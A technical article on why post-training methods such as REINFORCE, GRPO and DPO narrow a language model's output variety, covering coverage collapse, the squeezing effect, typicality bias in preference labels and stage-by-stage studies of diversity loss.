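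### One policy-gradient step

The simplest case to analyse is a tabular policy, in which every whole response $y$ has its own logit $\theta_y$ and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind GRPO and most other policy-gradient methods, moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward $J$ fastest. Changing one logit shifts every probability, because they must sum to 1:

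$$\frac{\partial \pi(y')}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y')\big(\mathbf{1}[y'=y] - \pi(y)\big).$$

Multiplying by the rewards and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

The bracket is the response's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average. The factor in front arises because the policy learns from its own samples. A response that it gives one time in fifty contributes to a fiftieth of the updates. (Inverse probability scaling, one of the proposed corrections, targets this factor.)

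The table applies one step of size 1 to the earlier example, with three correct answers and one wrong one.

| | A | B | C | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Advantage | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Change in logit | +0.190 | +0.038 | +0.008 | −0.236 |
| After one step | 0.588 | 0.101 | 0.0196 | 0.292 |

The three correct answers have the same advantage, but A's logit rises five times as much as B's and 25 times as much as C's, so the odds of A over B go from 5 to 5.8. C becomes slightly less likely even though its logit rises, because A's rises so much more.

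The imbalance grows as training continues. When the steps are very small, $e^{-\theta_A}$, $e^{-\theta_B}$ and $e^{-\theta_C}$ all fall at the same rate, so the differences between them stay fixed. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, these quantities start at 2, 10 and 50. Since the first must stay positive, the second stays above 8 and the third above 48. B's weight before rescaling, $e^{\theta_B}$, can therefore rise only from 0.10 to 0.125, and C's from 0.02 to 0.021, while A's can grow without limit. When D has fallen to 1%, A has about 95% of the probability, B 3% and C 0.5%. If training had kept the reference's odds, they would have had 80%, 16% and 3%.

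Without a penalty, if the objective does not depend on how probability is divided among the correct answers, exact gradient training moves towards giving all of it to the correct answer that was most likely under the reference model. Convergence is very slow near the end.

A KL penalty does not change the first step, because the penalty term, $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, is zero for every response until the policy has moved. Once A has 95% of the probability and B has 3%, the penalty favors B over A by 1.84β. At β = 0.1 that is 0.18, enough for B to start recovering. At β = 0.001 it is 0.0018, and the gap between A and B keeps widening. This would explain why most runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 collapsed onto the more likely one.

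### Coverage collapse

The same factor can leave a better response with a low probability. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with coverage, which for a single prompt is one divided by the policy's probability of giving an optimal response. A coverage of 6 means one sample in six is optimal, so lower is better.

Their construction has one prompt, and the goal is for the policy's average reward to end up within ε of the maximum. The best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6 under the base model, which is also the reference model. The second-best response has a slightly lower reward, 1 − 3ε, but a probability of 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over about 1/ε responses with a reward of 0.

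With ε = 0.01, the runner-up's reward is 0.97, and there are 100 worthless responses with a probability of 0.5% each. The average reward is 0.49. A step of size 1 raises the runner-up's logit by 0.16 and the best response's by 0.085, because the runner-up is twice as likely and its advantage is almost as large. Each worthless response is so improbable that its logit falls by only about 0.002. The worthless responses therefore lose their share mainly because the runner-up's logit rises so much. The best response's logit rises less than the runner-up's, so its share shrinks too.

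The average reward rises throughout this phase because probability moves from worthless responses to the runner-up, which is nearly as good as the best response. Eventually the runner-up has almost all the probability. The best response then has a tiny probability and an advantage of only about 3ε. The gradient is the product of the two, so training reaches a long plateau just below the maximum reward.

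Huang and colleagues prove that before the policy can settle within ε of the maximum, its coverage must pass through a value between $\tfrac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$. At ε = 0.001, the best response therefore falls from one sample in six to between one in 390 and one in 8,100. At ε = 0.01, the lower limit is 1.7, which is better than the starting value of 6, so the theorem does not guarantee a collapse. It guarantees one only when the two good responses have nearly equal rewards, which differ by 0.003 at ε = 0.001.

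A difference of 0.003 may not matter much if the only goal is a high reward. It matters more for variety, because acceptable responses to an open-ended prompt usually have nearly equal rewards. In this construction, training turns the base model's 2-to-1 preference between two almost equally good responses into a preference of several hundred to one or more.

The theorem holds for any strength β of the KL penalty towards the base model. The best response starts with half the runner-up's probability, and the policy has to reverse that to get within ε. The penalised optimum does this only if β is at most about 2.2ε. A stronger penalty would limit the collapse, but its optimum would not get within ε. A penalty weak enough to allow the reversal pulls noticeably on the best response only after its probability has collapsed, and even then the step is smaller because the probability is small.

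The penalty still helps with recovery. At ε = 0.001 and the highest learning rate that the theorem covers, recovery takes at least about 680 steps with a penalty and at least about 4 × 10²⁵ without one, and the true numbers may be much larger. In a numerical demonstration with a wider reward gap, where the runner-up earned 0.8 and the best response started at 1/16, training with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Periodically resetting the reference to the current policy reduced this to 2,911 steps. The collapse is therefore temporary in principle, but a developer who saw the reward level off might reasonably stop training before the recovery.

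High coverage also doesn't guarantee variety, since a policy that always gives the same optimal response has perfect coverage. A method that provably preserves coverage may therefore still produce a model that repeats itself. In the example with answers A to D, all three correct answers are optimal, so coverage improves from 1.6 to almost 1 while B and C disappear.

### When the model cannot represent the ideal distribution

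For correctness rewards, the ideal is the "odds kept" outcome with no errors left. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this the filtered model, and the penalised optimum approaches it as β goes to zero. A real model may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case the objective determines which imperfect substitute is preferred.

If two policies are correct with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the difference between their scores is

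$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2) - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_1 - \mathrm{KL}_2\big),$$

where each KL term is that policy's divergence from the base model. As β shrinks, any advantage in correctness eventually outweighs everything else. Dymetman compares a policy that is 93% correct and close to the filtered model with one that is 98% correct but gives a single answer 88% of the time. On his numbers, the objective prefers the repetitive policy at any β below about 0.064.

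Dymetman argues that repetitive policies tend to have this advantage in correctness. A model only has to memorise the next token at each position to give one correct answer every time, whereas matching the filtered model requires it to coordinate its probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge, which is provably impossible for some models and tasks. He presents the resulting collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

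His example is small enough to compute exactly. Each response has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if its last token matches its first. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The model being trained conditions only on the previous token, so it can't use the first token when it generates the third. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 combined, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%, and at β = 0.01 it had 99.6%.

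Limited capacity explains only part of the collapse. A model that conditions only on the previous token can give at most three different responses if it is always correct, so full correctness requires the drop from nine responses to three. But the model could still divide its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. That policy would be just as correct as always answering 000 and closer to the base model, so it would score higher at every β. The final drop from three responses to one must therefore come from the path that gradient ascent took.

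A second result from Dymetman supports this reading. When he let the model see both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient ascent from the base model still led to collapse at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. Dymetman suggests that the steep early gain in correctness drives the policy towards a single response before it can get near the filtered model. He also found that, among models that see one token back, the one closest to the filtered model by forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, so keeping the variety in that case would have meant giving up a lot of correctness.

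### From tabular policies to language models

The proofs and calculations so far use exact gradients, and most of them give each response its own logit. A language model has no separate logit for each response, and any one long response is so improbable that a step proportional to its probability would be too small to matter.

A version of the formula does hold token by token. If every context had its own logits, the expected step on a token's logit would be the probability of reaching that context, times the token's probability, times its advantage. The bias towards likely options would then operate wherever a response could go more than one way, such as where a story turns towards a wedding or a funeral. An option's probability at that point can be large even when the probability of the complete story is tiny.

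In a real network, though, contexts share parameters, so raising the probability of one response also raises that of similar ones. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, observed that supervised fine-tuning on one response at first also raised the probability of its rephrasings, and even of unrelated English sentences, though most of these probabilities later fell. Shared parameters could preserve varied wording by raising the probability of paraphrases that a tabular policy would lose. They could also spread a favoured ending from one story to thousands of others.

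Exact gradients also leave out sampling noise. With 16 samples for a prompt, an answer with a 2% probability does not appear 72% of the time, and a correct answer that does not appear gets no credit. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each parameter, which changes how closely the step follows the raw gradient.

Because their construction is so simple, Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to persist under noise and in more complex models. They acknowledge that their theory treats a response as a single unit and that their full convergence guarantees, which concern the remedies, cover only models with fixed features. The theorems here do not establish how much of the repetition in a large model comes from this mechanism. Measuring that would require tracking the odds among acceptable responses throughout training, starting from the reference model.

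### The squeezing effect

DPO learns from fixed pairs and needs no samples from the policy, so the factor π(y) might seem irrelevant to it. Ren and Sutherland show that it comes back through the rejected response. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of a rejected option $y^-$ in a softmax. The derivative of $\log \pi(y^-)$ with respect to the logit of option $i$ is $\mathbf{1}[i=y^-] - \pi(i)$, so a step of size η against it changes the logits by

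$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\pi(i) \quad (i \neq y^-), \qquad \Delta\theta_{y^-} = -\eta\,\big(1-\pi(y^-)\big).$$

When training rejects one option, every other option gains in proportion to its probability. The table shows a step of size 1 for four options, first with the fourth option rejected and then with the first rejected.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
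| Fourth rejected | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| First rejected | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Rejecting the fourth option frees only 0.04 of probability, but the first option gains 0.12. The rest comes from the second and third options, which nobody rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected option always loses and that the most likely of the others always gains. For small steps, an option $i$ gains only if

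$$\pi(i) + \pi(y^-) > \sum_j \pi(j)^2.$$

The right-hand side is large when the distribution is already concentrated, which makes it harder for anything but the top option to gain. A rejected option that was likely to begin with makes it easier, as the last row shows. The effect is therefore worst when training pushes down something that the model already considered improbable. (Gated gradients, another proposed correction, weaken the push on rejected responses.)

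Ren and Sutherland showed the difference in a 50-class classifier with several likely classes. When they pushed down the most likely class, its probability moved to the other likely ones. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely class gained a lot of probability and all the others fell, including the other likely ones.

This is closely related to the policy-gradient step. In the example with answers A to D, raising the average reward is the same as lowering the probability of D, the only wrong answer. The expected REINFORCE step is exactly the squeezing step for rejecting D, with η equal to D's probability of 0.38. C lost probability there for the same reason that the second and third options lose it here. A policy trained on its own samples mostly rejects responses to which it assigns high probability, which is the milder case, but DPO's pairs often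 come from other models or from people, and both responses may be improbable under the policy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

The table leaves out half of DPO, which also raises the preferred response. If both responses belong to the same softmax, the terms that cause squeezing cancel, and only the two named logits move. Suppose that training prefers the second option and rejects the fourth. One step of size 1 gives 0.53, 0.41, 0.04 and 0.01, and the first option remains 14 times as likely as the third. A tabular policy trained with DPO would therefore not show the squeezing effect at all. (Whether such steps ever reverse the reference's ranking of a pair is a matter for the training experiments.)

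In a language model, the cancellation holds only up to the first token where the two responses differ. After that, the model predicts each token of the rejected response from a context that does not occur in the preferred one, and the direct push there is only downward. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation, argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, and leave to future work a detailed analysis of how the two pushes interact.

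### Evidence from DPO training

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs from one of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they regularly measured the log-probability of many kinds of response, including the preferred and rejected ones, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

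During DPO, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widened, as intended, but both became less likely, as did nearly every other response the researchers tracked. These probabilities fell much faster than during supervised fine-tuning at a similar learning rate. Because probabilities must sum to 1, some other responses must have become more likely.

At each position in each preferred response, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the current model's most likely next token. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, or passes through the data. By comparison, the log-probability of the preferred response itself had risen from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that DPO made the models' next-token predictions much more concentrated, including in contexts taken from the preferred responses.

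The rise in the sum is less direct evidence that the models came to imitate their reference. The researchers chose the top token again at each measurement, so the sum would also rise if the model became confident in a token the reference did not favour. The single-softmax proof suggests that the reference's top tokens gained probability, and Ren and Sutherland interpret the result as a sign that training reinforced the starting model's biases, but the sum does not test either claim.

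Each top token in this measurement continues the preferred text up to that point, not the previous top tokens. The resulting string is therefore neither the model's greedy output nor its mode, and may not read as a sentence. Ren and Sutherland caution that the most confident tokens "do not necessarily form a preferred response". They suggest that the growing concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference tuning.

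Two further results support squeezing as the cause. More supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which leaves the models' predictions more concentrated and the rejected responses less likely, made the other responses decline faster during DPO. Including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that DPO no longer pushed down something improbable, made the other responses decline more slowly and the top tokens gain less. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. DPO's loss on such pairs is small, but the paper finds that the downward push on the rejected response can remain disproportionately large.

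The change to fine-tuning improved the final models too. After four epochs of DPO, the modified Qwen model's answers beat the standard one's in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. Before DPO, the modified model had won only 47% with either judge. These comparisons measured quality, and Ren and Sutherland did not measure whether repeated samples from the modified model were more varied.

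## Evidence from human preference labels

Training can favour the reference model's likely responses even when the reward is the same for all good responses. If human raters also prefer likely responses, the reward will favour them too, and the best policy itself becomes more concentrated. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this preference among raters is the more fundamental cause of mode collapse. They propose that raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text when quality is equal. Psychology gives some reason to expect this bias, because people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

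### The exponent γ

Zhang and colleagues model the reward behind raters' choices as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's actual quality, the log-likelihood under a base model is a proxy for typicality, and α sets how much typicality adds to the reward. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

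The best policy multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The typicality term contributes $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power α/β. Collecting the powers gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the best policy's distribution relative to the reference model's. If two responses are equally good and the reference model is 5 times as likely to produce one as the other, the best policy is $5^\gamma$ times as likely to produce it.

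In the earlier example with three correct answers, an α of 0.05 gives A an extra reward over B of 0.05 × ln 5, or about 0.08. At β = 0.1, γ is 1.5.

| | A | B | C | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| No bias, β = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| α = 0.05, β = 0.1 (γ = 1.5) | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.00003 |
| α = 0.05, β = 0.01 (γ = 6) | 0.9999 | 0.00006 | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |

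With the bias, a weaker penalty makes the exaggeration worse, and at β = 0.01 the model almost never gives B or C.

The derivation uses the same $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to measure typicality and to anchor the KL penalty, but developers usually anchor the penalty to the SFT model, while Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a base model. If the two models differ, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}} \cdot \pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha/\beta} \cdot \exp(r_{\text{true}}/\beta)$. This policy exaggerates the SFT model's preferences only where they match the base model's. If the base model made B five times as likely as A, the bias in the third row would reduce A's lead over B from 5 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1.

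### The test on HelpSteer

HelpSteer is a public dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues used its training set to form 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. They then used logistic regression to predict which response in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference between the two responses' averages.

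The coefficient, their estimate of α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When they used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

The effect is moderate. In the matched pairs, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token. Moving a response from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above it raises its predicted chance of getting the higher rating from about 41% to 59%. Raters still often chose the less typical response.

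Zhang and colleagues also checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models, sampling 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred response was the more likely one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the lowest figure could be due to chance. Rates were lowest, between about 52% and 56%, on OpenAI's TL;DR summaries, which people had labelled. Two of the other datasets are weaker evidence about people, since GPT-4 labelled one (UltraFeedback) and the other (Skywork) mixes sources. The check also did not control for correctness. If good answers are generally more likely than bad ones, even unbiased raters would be expected to produce rates above 50%.

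The closest thing to an independent replication comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. It compared these with scores based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text, for 56 language models. The correlations with human preference ranged from 0.31 to 0.46. Most of the reward models and all of the AI judges in the same comparison did worse. (The paper treats a higher correlation as closer agreement with people, so its scores presumably rise as perplexity falls.)

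On the 60% of pairs that raters considered most similar in quality, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.33. Some decline is inevitable when the pairs differ less, but the drop also suggests that part of the original correlation came from quality. The remaining correlation is consistent with typicality bias. However, the language models were instruction-tuned, so their perplexities measure how typical a response is for an assistant, not necessarily for a base model.

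### Typicality or quality

Responses matched on correctness can still differ in quality, since one may be clearer, better organised or more complete. A base model may well assign the worse one a lower probability. The regression would then attribute the raters' preference for better writing to typicality.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to build pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made a model's stories less predictable, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one, a map shows a river, and the next line says the river has not existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. But three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with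 one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but they show how a preference for predictable text can reflect sound judgement of quality.

Rating scales are also coarse, which adds to the difficulty. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct comparisons to a successor of HelpSteer, and annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. If correctness ratings are similarly coarse, many pairs with equal correctness ratings differ in correctness.

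Raters' errors could also make the estimate of α too low. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that ratings of specific errors may depend on style, since people are more likely to believe a confident statement. If raters similarly overestimate the correctness of familiar-sounding text, matching responses on correctness ratings hides some of their preference for it.

The HelpSteer regression did not include length, which is another possible confounder. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that the average log-probability per token rose with length in reasoning data from four models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that raters favour the longer response on some prompts. Together, these tendencies could produce a positive α even if raters were indifferent to typicality.

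The linear relationship between reward and log-likelihood cannot hold everywhere either. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, review earlier studies in which quality rose with likelihood up to a point close to the typical information content of human writing, then fell. A regression on ordinary responses therefore doesn't show that raters would like a model's most likely response.

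Tan and colleagues show that among large batches of text sampled from a tuned model, those with a higher average reward have a lower average log-likelihood under the model before tuning. This isn't evidence against typicality bias, because it would hold whatever raters prefer. It follows from the formula for the optimal policy, in which $\log \pi^*$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus $r/\beta$ plus a constant. The average of $\log \pi^*$ is nearly the same in every large batch, so a batch with a higher average reward must have a lower average $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

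### From a coefficient to a collapse

The formula gives the wrong γ for long responses when α comes from the HelpSteer regression, because the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response and the regression used the average per token. If we ignore this difference and assume that the whole HelpSteer effect is typicality bias, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give γ = 6.7, which would turn odds of 5 to 1 into about 48,000 to 1.

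Averaging is a reasonable way to model raters. As *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) points out, a rater who chose by total likelihood would be biased towards short responses. But it changes the exponent. For responses that are all $T$ tokens long, the average is the total divided by $T$, and the exponent becomes

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta T}.$$

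At 200 tokens, with the same α and β, γ is only 1.03. The two 200-token responses in the earlier example were 36 nats apart under the reference model, and the bias would widen that gap by about one nat.

A small exponent can still affect how often a model produces one kind of response rather than another. Suppose that stories ending at a wedding are 0.1 nats per token more likely than equally good stories ending at a funeral. An α of 0.57 gives every wedding story an extra reward of 0.057. This multiplies the odds of a wedding by 1.8 at β = 0.1 and by about 300 at β = 0.01. The same labels could therefore cause mild exaggeration or near-total collapse, depending on the penalty β.

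Even this assumes that α and β are in the same units. The HelpSteer estimate of α is in log-odds of receiving the higher helpfulness rating, and DPO's loss also uses log-odds, so α and β are at least comparable there. In RLHF, developers can rescale a reward model's scores, and multiplying the scores by ten without changing β also multiplies γ − 1 by ten.

*Verbalized Sampling* states in the abstract of its ICML 2026 version that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". The HelpSteer result supports the narrower claim that raters tend to prefer likelier text among responses with equal correctness ratings. Establishing how much collapse this preference causes would require training one model on the original labels and another on labels with the effect of likelihood removed, then comparing the variety of their responses.

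### Reward models and AI judges

In RLHF, raters' preferences reach the policy only through a reward model, which can weaken or strengthen them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that a reward model may strongly favor a feature that correlates only modestly with human labels. A reward model's α could therefore be larger than the raters'.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found signs that reward models prefer common words. The researchers had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to prompts asking for the greatest, best or worst thing ever. More frequent English words received significantly higher scores in eight of the ten models for "greatest", ten for "best" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common, so the researchers then controlled for sentiment,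 and the effect remained significant in five, two and eight models respectively. This suggests that reward models retain some of their base models' bias toward common words, but a word's overall frequency is a poor guide to how likely it is as an answer to a particular question.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) scored 4,800 complete responses with five reward models and measured how much more likely each response was under a given language model than under a panel of others. This measure's correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Subtracting the panel's typical value removes whatever makes a response likely under all the language models, so the test can detect a preference for particular models' styles but not a general typicality bias. The test is still relevant to imitation of the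 reference model, because a reward model that scores the reference model's style lower would push the policy away from it.

AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare responses, also supply many preference labels. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that such judges overrate likely text when grading descriptions of data and grammar corrections. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Four of the six judges in their main comparison favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did, whether or not the judge had written them. Labels from such judges would have a larger α than human labels.

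Likelihood explains only part of judges' choices. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that one judge's preferences between answers in different languages had correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own output when its perplexity was similar to that of other models' output.

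Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training teaches a model to like predictable text. They had the base, SFT and DPO versions of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, judge pairs of stories by the other family. If preference labels taught this liking, the tuned models should have favoured the more predictable story more than their base models did. When the models were asked which story was better, the central estimate of this increase was less than one percentage point for every tuned model. The study used only ten story prompts, so the results don't rule out an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

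As a rough comparison, HelpSteer's α of 0.57 corresponds, for evenly matched responses, to about 14 percentage points of preference for each nat per token of difference. The upper limits on the increase in the tuned judges' preference were about 7 points per nat or less. Tuning therefore did not produce the full HelpSteer effect in these judges, although they learned from other data and are not reward models. The test also could not fully separate the effect of predictability from that of training stage, because the two stories in each pair came from different stages.

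The same models' writing did become more predictable, but mostly before DPO. When scored by a base model from the other family, Zephyr's SFT stories had 25% lower surprisal per token than its base model's stories, and its DPO stories had 24% lower. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9% and 7%. The DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT stories to each family's own final model, so preference training still changed the writing, but it did not make the stories more predictable to an outside model.

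## Training experiments: does tuning overturn the reference, and at which stage is variety lost?

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured models before and during training and found that DPO reverses few of the rankings on which the reference model and human raters disagree. DPO would reverse most of them if it reached its optimum. Other researchers have tracked the variety of a model's responses from the base model through each stage of tuning, and they disagree about which stage causes the loss of variety.

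### Rankings before and after DPO

Chen and colleagues trained three open models, GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each. The preference pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two responses from Anthropic's models. They first trained each model with SFT, then used the result as the reference for its DPO run. The researchers counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model gave the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one.

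They then tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. At the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The training loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

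Training therefore mostly preserved the reference's order on these pairs. It exaggerated the reference's odds when raters agreed with the reference, and usually reduced them without reversing them when raters disagreed. This is only indirect evidence about mode collapse, because the pairs are fixed texts by other models, and a model can rank two texts correctly while being very unlikely to write either.

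### How far the loss has to fall

A short theorem explains why the loss can fall so much while so few rankings change. Let $c$ be the log-probability the reference model gives the rejected response minus the log-probability it gives the preferred one.

Let Δ be the number of nats by which training has shifted the log-odds towards the preferred response. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which depends on Δ but not on $c$. The ranking becomes correct when Δ reaches $c$, so the pair is correctly ranked exactly when

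$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

Every pair starts with Δ = 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The table shows how far the loss must fall at β = 0.1. The last column gives the gradient strength at that point, which is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$.

| Reference's lead for the rejected response (nats) | Loss at which the ranking flips | Gradient weight left, relative to the start |
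|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 54% |
| 36 | 0.027 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.3% |

A lead of 50 nats is not unusual for long responses. The two 200-token responses in the earlier example were 36 nats apart. By the time training has nearly overcome a 50-nat lead, the loss and gradient on that pair are close to zero. A smaller β makes the reversal easier. At β = 0.01, the order of the same pair reverses when the loss is still 0.47.

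Some of the reference's "wrong" rankings reflect length more than preference, because raters often prefer longer responses, which tend to have a lower total probability. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones. On HH-RLHF, the 14 models they tested ranked only about 46% of test pairs correctly by total probability, which is worse than guessing, and 50% to 53% by average probability per token.

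### The gap between ideal and observed rankings

The formula for the best policy predicts much higher accuracy. If a share $a$ of raters prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ and their choices follow the logistic model, perfect optimisation multiplies the reference model's odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ by $\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$.

Chen and colleagues applied this to AlpacaFarm, a dataset with four human votes on each pair, and compared the result with four released models: Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma and Llama 2 Chat. The models ranked 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly by total probability. The ideal accuracy depends on β, which they varied from 0.01 to 10. The median ideal accuracy was between 93% and 99%. With probabilities averaged over length, the models ranked 53% or 54% of the pairs correctly, compared with median ideal accuracies of 73% to 98%.

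The researchers also measured two of these models after SFT but before DPO. With DPO, Zephyr's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 42.1% and Tulu 2's from 41.9% to 42.1%. Such similar accuracies could hide reversals that cancel out, but they are consistent with the training runs, which had few reversals.

The ideal figure is optimistic, though. When all four raters agreed, the calculation put the odds in favour of their preferred response at about 1,000 to 1, which at β = 0.1 adds 69 nats to that response. If nine in ten people would have preferred it, the addition would be only 22 nats, too little to overcome many of the leads that the reference model gives to the other response. The released models had also trained on other data. The gap of 19 to 59 percentage points therefore reflects incomplete optimisation, imperfect generalisation and an optimistic estimate of the raters' certainty.

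Higher ranking accuracy would not necessarily mean better responses anyway. During DPO on Pythia, accuracy and the model's win rate against its reference rose together at first. Once the weights had moved further from the reference, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. (When the researchers weakened the reference term in the loss, the two measures also moved apart.)

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) later found a stronger form of the same conflict in *ECHO*. They tuned 17 versions of Llama 2 on UltraFeedback with different losses and settings. The better a version ranked unseen pairs, the less often two public reward models scored its responses above the base model's (rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79). The experiment also shows that training can overturn far more of the reference's rankings than Chen and colleagues' DPO runs did.

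### Following variety from stage to stage

Earlier studies located the loss of variety at different stages of training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. The experiment found no meaningful difference on instruction-following tasks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a 2024 study by O'Mahony and colleagues that attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, as well as later studies that attributed the loss in storytelling to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT.

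Karouzos and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of stages. They used 13 checkpoints of about 7 billion parameters each from Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released the weights after every stage. Two of its branches, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. A third branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 responses at temperature 0.6 and calculated the average distance between the responses' embeddings.

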